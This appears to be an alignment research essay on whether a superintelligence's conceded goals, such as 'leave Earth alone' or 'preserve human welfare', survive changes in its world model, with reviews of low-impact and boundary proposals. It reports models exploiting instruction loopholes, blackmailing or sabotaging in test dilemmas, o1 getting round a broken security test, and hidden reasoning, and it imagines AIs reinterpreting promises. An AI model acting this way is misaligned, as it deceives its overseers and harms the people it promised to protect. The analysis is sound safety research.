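In the modified AI's weighted sum, U' = (1 − w)A + wH, if the gap between the best and worst values of H is R points, then H can outweigh a loss of at most

wR / (1 − w)

points of A. With w = 0.2 and R = 100, the limit is 25 points. Suppose that protecting what H measures costs 20 points of A. The AI pays.

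Now suppose its world model changes, and under the new reading of H the best and worst outcomes differ by only 1 point. The limit falls to 0.25 points, and the AI stops making the sacrifice. It has not changed w, and it still weighs H exactly as the formula requires.

De Blanc's averaging over old states is enough to cause this if the translation is vague. Suppose H gave 100 to "humans are thriving" and 0 to everything else. If the best state in the new ontology has a 51% chance of corresponding to thriving, and the worst has a 50% chance, H now gives them 51 and 50. H is still defined everywhere, but it is now almost flat.

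The same collapse would not change the behaviour of an AI with a single goal. It would pursue the one remaining point as hard as it had pursued the hundred, just as the classical-atoms agent still pursues its improbable worlds as hard as it can. A conceded term has to compete with A, so a fall in its size can change what the AI does.

The range of A could shrink instead, which would favour the humans. If it fell to 1 point while H kept its 100, the AI would give up that whole point for a gain of just over 4 points in H. But there is some reason to expect H to shrink more. An AI develops its world model partly to serve its goals, and for most of its history its only goal was A, so the distinctions it keeps will probably be more useful for evaluating A than H.

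The amount the AI gives up by keeping a term can also change while the term's meaning stays the same. If the AI learns to make twice as many paperclips from a given amount of matter, sparing Earth may mean giving up 40 points of A instead of 20. That is more than the 25 that H can outweigh, even on the original reading.

The agreement could require the AI to rescale H to 100 points after every shift. This would restore the limit of 25, but it would also magnify the gap between 50% and 51% a hundredfold, and that gap may be an accident of the translation. The AI might then make large sacrifices that help nobody. The agreement could instead make H an absolute constraint that no amount of A can outweigh. This removes the problem of weights, but the constraint would forbid nothing if a shift left H with an empty reading.

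### A bet against a better forecaster

All these examples assume that w stays fixed, whereas an efficient agreement between parties with different beliefs would shift it towards the better forecaster. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* derives this for two players who build a machine to act for both of them. Each player has a utility function and a model of the environment, and each knows what the other believes. The main theorem shows that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, at every step, the machine maximises

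w₁ P₁ E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂ E₂[U₂]

for some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that player 1's model gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is how well player 1 will do according to player 1's own model. The other terms do the same for player 2. Each player's influence is thus a starting weight multiplied by a forecasting record.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when it sees red and everything to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet that will leave one of them with no cake.

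Suppose that humans make such a bet with a superintelligence. The humans' weight starts at 0.2 and the AI's at 0.8. The machine then observes something to which the AI's model assigned ten times as much probability as the humans' model did. The ratio of the weights goes from 1:4 to 1:40, so the humans' share drops to about 0.024. If H has a range of 100 points, it can now outweigh at most 2.5 points of A. A second such observation lowers the limit to 0.25 points, the same as when H lost 99% of its range.

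The theorem also bears on ontology, though the paper does not discuss ontological shifts. The two players' models must share the same actions and observations, but they can contain different states. The machine can therefore evaluate the humans' utility entirely within the humans' own world model, so their terms never need to be redefined for a new one. But the humans' weight in the machine's decisions falls relative to the AI's every time their model predicts worse than the AI's model, and it falls to zero permanently if the machine observes something their model ruled out completely.

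The theorem best fits a bargain in which the parties build a joint successor, or the AI rewrites itself to serve both sides. It doesn't apply to an AI that merely makes a promise. Even where it fits, it requires the players to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but humans who know that the AI predicts better should adopt its forecasts. If both sides come to share the same beliefs, the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

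Adopting the AI's forecasts means trusting it to report them honestly, and the paper lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems it leaves open. It also suggests that a player might give up some weight for information, so the humans could lose influence that way instead. They don't have to accept either arrangement, since Pareto optimality is a standard of efficiency that even a policy ignoring one player completely can meet. Humans could insist on a fixed weight and forgo the expected gains from betting, which looks wise when the other player is a superintelligence.

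### The same skill for both goals

The AI may be better at preserving the conceded term H than these arguments imply. To keep pursuing its original goal A after its world model changes, it must be able to work out what A refers to in the new model. If it has a general method for this, it can apply the same method to H. It would then need only a motive to do so, which modifying its goals is supposed to provide. De Blanc's method supports this view because it chooses a map between the two world models without looking at the utility function. If the AI committed to using one map for both goals, it could not choose a separate interpretation of H.

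Nobody else checks how well the AI carries its original value over to a new world model. If the meaning of "paperclip" changes in the process, the AI will pursue the new version just as hard and may never regard the change as a mistake. The conceded term, by contrast, can be judged against what the humans would have accepted.

The AI may also have less guidance for applying the conceded term, H, than for applying its original value, A. When an unfamiliar case arises under A, it can consult its own evaluations for as long as they still apply. For H, it has a phrase, some examples and a group of people who may not understand the question. A superintelligence might predict very accurately what those people would say if they did understand. But this resolves the problem only if the AI also has a settled wish to use those predictions, which depends on the modification having installed that wish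 in the right form.

### Giving away one pencil

Current AI systems offer some evidence about what a model does when its goal favours one reading of an instruction but the speaker plainly meant another. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models that they controlled a robotic system holding objects such as pencils or gold rings. The models had to keep as many as possible but hand some over on request. A user then asked for "some". Giving one object literally satisfies the request, but people who ask for some pencils nearly always want more than one.

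Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. When Choi and colleagues asked separately how many objects the user wanted, both models answered "more than one" every time, so neither had misunderstood the request.

A second experiment used a card game with rules that could be read two ways. In one, a player gets 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped card with a black background and an H earns 10 points if "diamond-shaped and white" goes together, and 90 if "white or has an H" does. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a version that swapped the payoffs, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always chose the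 profitable grouping would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. When a rule had only one reading, all three applied it correctly at least 93% of the time.

These results are close to the cheapest-reading argument in one respect, because the models knew what the user wanted and some still chose the reading that suited their goal. But Choi and colleagues supplied that goal. The card-game prompt told the models to get as many points as they could, so choosing the reading that earned more points was arguably obedience. The models also showed little sign of weighing costs, since those that gave away one object did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive. The AI that promised to preserve Venice, by contrast, would care a great deal about how much it had to give up to keep that promise.

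Greater ability did not reliably lead to more exploitation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best at exploiting the card game, usually gave away more than one object. Models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 largely avoided the loophole in both experiments, though they often chose it in a third, which used multiple-choice stories about everyday requests. These results show that a system can understand an intention without following it. But the models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results are poor evidence of how often a superintelligence would exploit a term, especially a superintelligence that had changed its goals to want the term honoured.

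In some trials the models wrote out their choice of interpretation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that its card earned 10 points, then listed a second interpretation and argued for 90. Choi and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model does, and newer models may write out even less of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could choose one interpretation without mentioning the others.

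### Values added by training

Unlike a model looking for a loophole, a modified AI sincerely has the new value, but the value may not extend to situations that differ from those in which the AI learned it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

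Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The advice conversations also improved the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour, while the examples that resembled the test did not.

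A list of agreed cases may be a weak way to instill a conceded value, because the model can learn to match the cases without learning what they have in common. Kutasov and colleagues think that training generalizes more widely when it explains why some actions are better than others, and their results support this for the situations they tested. An AI that adopted "human welfare" along with the humans' reasons for caring about it might therefore hold to the term better than one that had learned only the correct verdicts.

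Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, but the dilemmas it originally failed required it to act on its own using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues believe that where the safety training left gaps, the model fell back on expectations from its earlier training on general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The values from safety training seem to have depended partly on a familiar setting and a familiar name.

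This is the best evidence here that values added later give way first, but the comparison is loose because the model fell back on expectations about how AIs in stories behave, which are not much like a paperclip maximiser's lasting goal. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes language models' character traits as "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly", so current models may have no stable original values for the added ones to compete with. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods work at larger scales, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

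Humans would have similar difficulty testing whether a concession had taken hold, because they could observe the AI only in situations that already existed. *How we measure alignment* says that a central question in OpenAI's research is how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations. In one study, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still informative, because models that did better in them tended to do better in use. But the tests and the real tasks came from the same period and involved the same kinds of objects. Passing a test under the old ontology is much weaker evidence of how the AI will interpret the term under a new one.

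None of these experiments changed what a model treats as existing. A closer test could use a small agent in something like de Blanc's corridor, with one goal it had from the start and another it adopted in exchange for help. Researchers could then replace its world model and measure how much of each goal survived. They would need to repeat the test with the goals swapped, since otherwise the original goal might do better only because it was easier to translate.

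## What could "leave Earth alone" come to mean, and would physical wording fix it?

"Leave Earth alone" seems easier to carry into a new world model than "human welfare". An AI has to keep track of planets to predict anything about the Solar System, and it only has to refrain from something to comply. But both "Earth" and "alone" have several readings, which have never differed in practice because nobody has been able to separate the planet from its inhabitants or cut off its sunlight.

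### What counts as Earth

People use "Earth" to mean a ball of rock, a place in orbit, a sunlit surface covered in living things, and, loosely, everybody who lives there. Any outsider who kept away would spare all of these at once, but a superintelligence could spare some and not others. It could move the people to an artificial habitat and take the rock, or leave the surface untouched and surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

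A Dyson sphere with a gap for Earth would lose very little. A planet of radius r at distance d from the Sun intercepts a disc of light with area πr², out of a sphere with area 4πd². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r at 6.37 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Other readings of "Earth" require the AI to give up very different amounts:

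| What "Earth" refers to | What the AI has to leave | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Living human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| The sunlit surface | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The planet as matter | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
| The planet and the star it orbits | The Sun | Nearly all the mass in the Solar System |

The bottom row would matter to an AI that wanted the Sun for something other than light. The essay *on eating the sun* describes the Sun as the best nearby source of what computers are made from. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is stored in its mass. Reversible computing might let the computer run without using that energy quickly. An AI with this plan would regard the energy the Sun radiates as wasted, and it could not satisfy a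 clause about the Sun by leaving a gap in a shell.

In the weighted-sum model, suppose the AI's original goal runs from 0 to 1 with its share of the Solar System's resources. If it wants light, a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the conceded term is enough to keep Earth lit. If it wants mass and the clause covers the Sun, the weight has to be about a half. (An AI that already had a hundred billion other stars could spare this one for a tiny weight again.)

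### Would it spare the sunlight?

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds to people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77.18. Nobody can count on Arnault to give them that amount merely because he would not miss it. Similarly, a superintelligence that does not care about sparing Earth might not give up even that small share of sunlight.

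Yudkowsky expects trade to fail for the reason Mohseni raised, that human work may be worth less than the resources it uses. His argument also requires at least one AI that tries to capture all the available light, and he argues that companies will build such systems because solving hard problems takes persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1, which was taking a computer security test when the machine it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of that machine with a command that printed the answer.

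Readers objected to the analogy. Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the analogy. One reader thought Arnault would refuse $77 to a stranger only because there are billions of strangers, and would probably pay it to save an alien species from extinction. Another replied that humans might not be the only claimants, since every earlier generation of AI could ask for a planet too. A third pointed out that humans are asking to keep something they already have, which most people would grant more readily than a gift.

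Some readers cited an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an AI might care about humans slightly, which would be enough if sparing them took almost no resources. But the resources needed depend on what the AI has to preserve. One reader observed that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would still let them die if leaving the planet under them intact cost more than a dollar. Another, who thought some concern for humans possible, agreed that storing people as software looks far more efficient than saving the physical Earth. An AI that means well could therefore also choose the reading of "leave Earth alone" that takes the fewest resources.

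Yudkowsky is right that the size of the Solar System protects nobody. He leaves open what happens if the AI has been given a reason to care, which a bargain is meant to supply. Even then, if the AI gave that reason a weight of one in a billion, this would be enough for it to leave Earth its sunlight, but not enough to stop it from taking the planet's matter if it wanted it.

### Metres, watts and kilograms

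The humans could drop the word "Earth" and write the clause in physical quantities. They could, for example, define an *excluded region* by requiring the AI to keep everything it controls at least a million kilometres from Earth's centre. This still relies on the word "Earth", because somebody has to locate Earth's centre. Coordinates fixed relative to the Sun would avoid the word, but Earth moves at 30 kilometres a second and would leave a sphere of that size in about nine hours. The clause could instead exclude the AI from the whole orbit, but the AI could still cut off Earth's sunlight without entering the region.

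An AI could honour a *guaranteed energy flow* while blocking all sunlight. Suppose it promises that 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts will always reach the planet. It could then enclose Earth in a black shell at about 5°C, which would radiate 340 watts of infrared onto every square metre of the surface and so deliver the promised total. Earth would settle at 5°C, in permanent darkness. Plants would die, and no machine could extract work from the heat, because nothing nearby would be colder.

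Today's drafters would anticipate this and specify visible light. Drafters in 1800 could have measured heat, but they did not have the second law of thermodynamics, which explains why the same quantity of energy can be useful or useless, so they might have thought specifying a quantity was enough. Nobody can rule out that today's physics lacks an equally important distinction.

Specifying visible light also leaves the Sun itself unprotected. A fusion lamp could give Earth as much light as it gets from the Sun for five billion years, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ kg of hydrogen, less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. The AI could take the Sun and put the lamp in its place. Many people would accept that if the lamp worked, but they might want to be asked first.

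A *fixed share of matter* has the advantage of growing with whatever the AI acquires. Suppose humans are to have a millionth of all the matter the AI controls. In the twentieth century, astronomers found that most matter in the universe is probably dark matter, which barely interacts with ordinary matter. An AI that could gather dark matter might give the humans only that, which would be useless to them. A better clause would divide everything into a million lots of equal mass and assign one to the humans at random, so that the AI could not choose which matter they get. This would protect their wealth but not Earth, which would probably be in one of the other 999,999 lots.

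### Every action reaches Earth

"Alone" raises a different difficulty, because no physical process leaves anything completely alone. If the AI moves a probe near Jupiter, the probe's gravity shifts Earth by an immeasurably small distance. A ban on all influence would forbid the AI from doing anything, so the clause needs a measure of how much influence is too much.

The list of known ways to influence a planet can also grow. Lawyers advised by physicists in 1900 might have banned influence through matter, light, and electrical and magnetic forces. They would not have thought of neutrinos, which physicists first proposed in 1930. Billions of them pass through every square centimetre of Earth each second. If the AI discovers a new channel like this, it might read "influence" as covering only the channels known when the parties signed, and use the new one freely. Or it might read the word broadly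 and find that it has been influencing Earth all along and cannot stop. It would then break the clause whatever it did, so the clause would give it no reason to prefer harmless influence to harmful influence.

Researchers have tried to define "alone" formally, mostly to prevent AI systems from causing damage while pursuing another goal. Their definitions differ in the *baseline*, the situation used as the comparison point to measure the AI's effects.

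### A world where nobody switched it on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how much impact counts. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To keep that world possible, they suggest sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so that there is a small chance the AI stays off.

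To measure R, they describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the full list of values, X means the AI is on and ¬X means it is off, then

R = max over v of | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X) |

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any particular list of values for the chosen quantities. The quantities don't need exact definitions. For example, the Shanghai stock prices could be whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in a world with no stock exchange. This is appealing for a bargain because the AI would need an interpretation that got billions of crude measurements right at once, whereas a single careful definition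 might fail at one point. But they accept that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set all the quantities to the expected values. They hope the measure would stop the AI before it got that far, but in a bargain with a superintelligence it may be too late for that.

Better forecasting would also break the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because of them and decides a close election. They want this to count as low impact, since nobody could have predicted it, and they note that the AI's limited foresight helps. Suppose a new world model lets the AI predict such things. One list of values is then nearly certain if the AI is on, and a different list if it is off. R is a difference between two probabilities, so it is close to 1 for serving apricots and cannot exceed 1 even for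 dismantling Earth. The penalty is now nearly the same for everything the AI might do, so it no longer restrains the AI.

This failure is an inference from the formula, but Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry. The AI calculates R with its own system for estimating probabilities, so the meaning of R might change if the AI modifies that system.

### Sushi, vases and reachable states

Requiring an AI to keep the world close to how it would have been without the AI can also cause problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed this with simple agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. Some agents under this requirement collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An AI that cured a disease as part of a bargain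 might have the same reason to bring the disease back.

Using the starting state as the baseline caused another problem. In one test, a belt carried sushi to a hungry diner, and agents with two of the three penalties took the dish away because the starting state could not be restored once the diner ate the sushi. If "alone" meant "as Earth was on the day of signing", the AI would have grounds to stop people from eating, building and growing old.

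Krakovna and colleagues got the best results from a baseline called *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. They point out that an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the baseline fails to penalize it for spilling coffee in the car, which would be wrecked anyway. Similarly, if the AI's machines are already building a Dyson sphere when the parties sign, they will finish it and block Earth's sunlight if the AI does nothing, so letting them finish counts as leaving Earth alone.

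The measure they combine with this baseline is *relative reachability*. Let ρ(x, s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. If c is the current state, b is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) Σₛ max(ρ(b, s) − ρ(c, s), 0)

It is the average loss of access across all the states the world could be in. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the average loss is larger.

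The penalty depends on what the AI can undo. If it can rebuild Earth from a description, as in the Venice example, it can still reach every state that contains Earth after dismantling the planet, so the version of the measure that ignores delays gives no penalty. The penalty also depends on how the ontology divides the world into states. If five of ten states contain Earth, the penalty for permanently losing the planet is at most 0.5. If a new ontology splits each of the other five states into a hundred, the maximum falls to 5/505, or about 0.01. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, but then somebody has to identify those states in the new ontology.

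### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid having to say what is valuable. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. For an action a in state s, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is its ordinary reward, Qᵢ is how well it could do at auxiliary goal i from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The baseline is again stepwise inaction. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because an agent that had to avoid only losses would have an incentive to disable its off switch.

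Turner and colleagues found that just five random auxiliary goals could produce cautious behaviour in their grid worlds, even though none of them described the damage to avoid. Most goals depend on some of the same things, so an agent that wedges a crate in a corner becomes less able to achieve many of them. Using random goals is attractive for a bargain between parties who share no concepts, because there is no word like "Earth" for the AI to reinterpret.

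The random goals still assign values to states, so they depend on an ontology. An AI with a new ontology could draw new random goals over its new states. Nearly any goal in a small room involves the crate, but hardly any goal defined over all the arrangements of matter in a galaxy involves Earth, so destroying the planet would barely change the AI's ability to pursue the rest. The method also preserves only the AI's own ability, so humans might lose everything they could do for themselves while the AI remained able to do it for them.

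*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers and raises the penalty after each observed violation. Raising the penalty after violations suits repeated small harms better than the loss of a planet.

### Boundaries made of information

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch starts from the thing to protect instead of the AI's effects. He divides the world into a living system's interior V, its environment E and a boundary between them. The boundary has an active part A, through which the system acts, and a passive part P, through which it perceives. For a person, V might be the organs, A the muscles and P the eyes and skin. Critch then measures *infiltration*, the influence that gets in without passing through P:

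I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ), combined over all times t

The term I is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the environment would add to a forecast of the system's next interior and actions if its present interior and boundary were already known. The baseline is perfect separation, where infiltration is zero, so nobody has to work out how history would have gone without the AI.

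Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, argues that boundaries are easier to point to than preferences. Different observers can often count the same bits of information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour, and he expects this to give boundaries a special role in bargaining. An AI with alien values could compute mutual information, but it would still have to know which boundary the humans meant, since cells, bodies, houses and countries all have one.

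Disaster is possible even with zero infiltration, because harm can reach Earth through P. Sunlight arrives through P, so if the AI blocked out the Sun, the loss of light would affect Earth through P too, as would a broadcast that talked everyone into despair. Critch adds that a living system needs an environment hospitable enough for it to keep functioning, as well as an intact boundary. Much of Earth's protection would depend on that condition, which requires the AI to understand what Earth's living systems are and what would count as their continuing.

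Critch's model has a single clock for the whole world. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doubts that this makes the concept useless. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant praised the work but objected to treating the interior and boundary as fixed sets of variables that persist along a single timeline. For Earth, the single clock is probably a minor problem, because light crosses the planet in a twenty-fifth of a second.

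A new channel of influence would do more damage. Suppose the AI discovers a force that can alter the activity of neurons from a distance. Using it is plainly infiltration under the old division of the world. But P consists of the parts of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, so the AI could redraw the division to put the affected features of each neuron in P. The force would then count as something people perceive.

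### What physical wording leaves out

Physical quantities should translate better than most human concepts, because the AI needs distance, energy and mass, or whatever replaces them, for its own plans. But physical wording can still fail to protect what people care about. The AI could translate "watts" perfectly, deliver every one of them, and still leave Earth dark and at 5°C.

Boundaries come closer to what people care about, and a researcher known as Davidad has proposed protecting them as a deliberately modest goal for AI safety. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes him as favouring defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considers far less ambitious than capturing human values. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as expecting that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from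 cancer, because a tumour grows inside a person's boundary and treating it would mean crossing that boundary.

Being left alone also means getting no help. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid on course for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Their workaround uses two AIs, each of which calculates one of the laser's coordinates. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so that the laser will miss and its own answer will have little impact. This works only while neither AI can detect that the other is running.

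Humans could instead add an exception for rescues, but the AI would then need to know what counts as rescuing them, and "rescue" is as open to reinterpretation as "welfare". Or they could require only that visible sunlight stay at its present strength, that the planet keep its present mass, and that no machines come inside the Moon's orbit. Under those terms the forests would keep growing, but the AI could still persuade everyone, by radio, to stop having children.

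## What could "preserve human welfare" come to mean, and would a computational definition fix it?

A promise to preserve human welfare refers directly to what people care about, so an AI could not keep it by leaving Earth dark and at 5°C. But a new world model could make the meanings of both "human" and "welfare" uncertain, and a convenient reading of either word would let the AI evade the promise. It could reinterpret "human" and devote its care to things that are not people, or reinterpret "welfare" and count terrible things it does to people as benefits.

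### Who is human?

At present, every sensible test of who is human picks out almost exactly the same eight billion individuals. They have human ancestors, human bodies and human minds. A superintelligence could make things that pass only some of these tests:

| | Human ancestry | Human body | Human mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upload (a program that reproduces someone's brain) | Arguable | No | Yes |
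| A descendant after many generations of genetic editing | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A living body grown without a working cortex | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mind assembled from a few parts of a human one | No | No | In part |

A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and an upload might use far less on efficient hardware, so an AI looking for the interpretation that requires the least energy would drop the requirement for a body. Some people would happily be uploaded, while others think the upload would be a replica and they would be dead. The AI could know every physical fact about the procedure and still have to choose between these views.

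Once uploads count as human, the AI can make more of them at will, and it has to decide how to combine everyone's welfare into one measure. If the clause protects the total, the AI could replace everyone alive with eight billion copies of one contented person. If the clause protects the average, the AI could run a quadrillion copies of that person. The original humans would then make up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the population, and the average would hardly change if they all died. The drafters could say that identical copies count only once, but the AI could give each copy a slightly different memory so that no two were identical.

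Genetic editing would work more slowly. Suppose each generation needs 10% fewer resources than the one before. After fifty generations, people would need about half a per cent of what their ancestors did, but each change would have been small enough that parents still saw their children as human. Biology doesn't settle whether the AI has preserved humanity or gradually replaced it.

Arbital's discussion of the diamond maximiser explains why facts alone cannot settle such cases. People are used to valuing whole human minds. When they learn that a mind consists of parts, such as brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide how to value something that has only some of those parts. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains that resemble ours but with a smaller frontal cortex. In Arbital's description, they can plan and feel empathy but lack recursive language, the ability to nest phrases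 inside other phrases. A scientist who knew all this for certain would still not know whether to care about a chimpanzee as a person.

Any definition of a person in terms of cognitive parts determines who counts as a person, whether or not its author meant it to. A definition that requires recursive language excludes chimpanzees, but also babies and some people who have had strokes. One that requires only planning and empathy includes chimpanzees and probably several other species. People using the word "human" haven't had to choose, because nothing alive today falls between humans and chimpanzees. An AI whose world model contained cognitive parts but no species would have to decide which combinations of parts count as human. Rebinding "human" to the new world model is therefore partly a decision about whom to value, and even an AI sincerely trying to get it right could not look up the answer.

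The humans in a bargain could lose out if a definition is too broad, as well as if it is too narrow. A broad definition makes them a small minority of those the clause protects. It might also cover the AI, since the AI can plan and use language. The AI could then honour the clause largely by looking after itself. Arbital suggests that an AI should refer borderline cases to its programmers, but this works only if the AI can still identify its programmers and they can understand the question.

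### Pleasure, desire and the list

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides their theories into the standard three groups. According to *hedonism*, a life is better the more its pleasure outweighs its pain. According to *desire theories*, it is better the more the person gets what they want. According to *objective list theories*, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses how AI could help people flourish, adds *perfectionism*, the view that a good life consists of exercising human capacities well.

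In ordinary life these accounts mostly agree. Developing a virtue helps someone reach a worthwhile goal, which brings satisfaction and usually some happiness. A person with good friends, absorbing work and decent health does well on every account, and a person who is starving and alone does badly, so doctors and governments can improve lives without settling the dispute. An AI that could edit minds, or run new ones, would be able to pull the accounts apart:

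| What the AI does | Pleasure | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people their friends, work and health | High | High | High |
| Floats them in tanks and feeds them a blissful illusion | Very high | Low, for anyone who wanted a real life | Low |
| Edits them to want only to count blades of grass, and gives them a lawn | Possibly low | Very high | Low |
| Makes them study, create and socialise against their will | Low | Low | High, unless freedom is on the list |

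The tanks come from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used them to argue that people want more than pleasant experiences. But an AI committed to hedonism need not keep human minds at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul that can choose either eighty years as a fulfilled human or a life of any length as a barely sentient oyster. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life is better. An oyster with a millionth of the human's pleasure per year would overtake the human after 80 million years. An AI could save time by running a million oyster-like minds at once. It would favor whichever kind of mind produced the most pleasure per watt, and there is no reason to expect that to be the human kind. The word "human" should rule out replacing people with such minds, so the AI would have another reason to loosen the word's meaning.

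John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, and that people who have experienced both can tell which are higher. That test might rule out a life of oyster-like pleasure, but an AI that can edit minds can also change which pleasures those people prefer.

Drafters might well prefer a desire theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a description of it as the dominant account of welfare among economists and philosophers over roughly the past century. It respects people's own choices, but it is the easiest account for an AI to satisfy by changing people instead of the world. Some desire theorists count only *idealised* desires, roughly those a person would have if fully informed. This handles the case of someone who wants a drink without knowing that it contains poison. It does not help the people counting grass, because they may already be fully informed and still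 want to count it.

The clause could instead count only desires that people would have regardless of what the AI did. The AI would then get no credit for satisfying desires it had installed, which would remove the incentive to edit people. But it would also get no credit for helping a child who grew up wanting to teach because the AI had provided a good school.

An objective list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, would be harder for an AI to satisfy by editing people, but each item is another term that may need rebinding. The AI could write a program to be someone's devoted friend, or copy a thorough knowledge of chemistry into their brain overnight. People already disagree about whether these would count as friendship and knowledge.

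Humans could demand that welfare not fall according to *any* of the accounts. This looks like the best simple wording, because each abuse in the table scores badly on at least one account, while ordinary good lives score well on all of them. But it still relies on "pleasure", "desire" and "friendship" keeping their meanings. Some philosophers think that different accounts of welfare apply to different kinds of being, such as adults and children, or humans and other animals. An AI that had turned everyone into software could argue that a different account now applied to them.

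Even a generous benefactor could misjudge what preserves human welfare. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility when discussing whether distant civilisations might pay a misaligned AI to spare humanity. He doubted that aliens would be good at buying what humans would want on reflection. They might instead buy each person freedom and a "wish-budget", under which many humans would not survive. Soares does not explain how they would die, but a wish could kill the person who makes it, or the neighbours. By the standards of a simple desire theory, the aliens would have treated everyone very well. An AI trying to keep its side of a bargain could make the same choice.

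### What if science has no place for experience?

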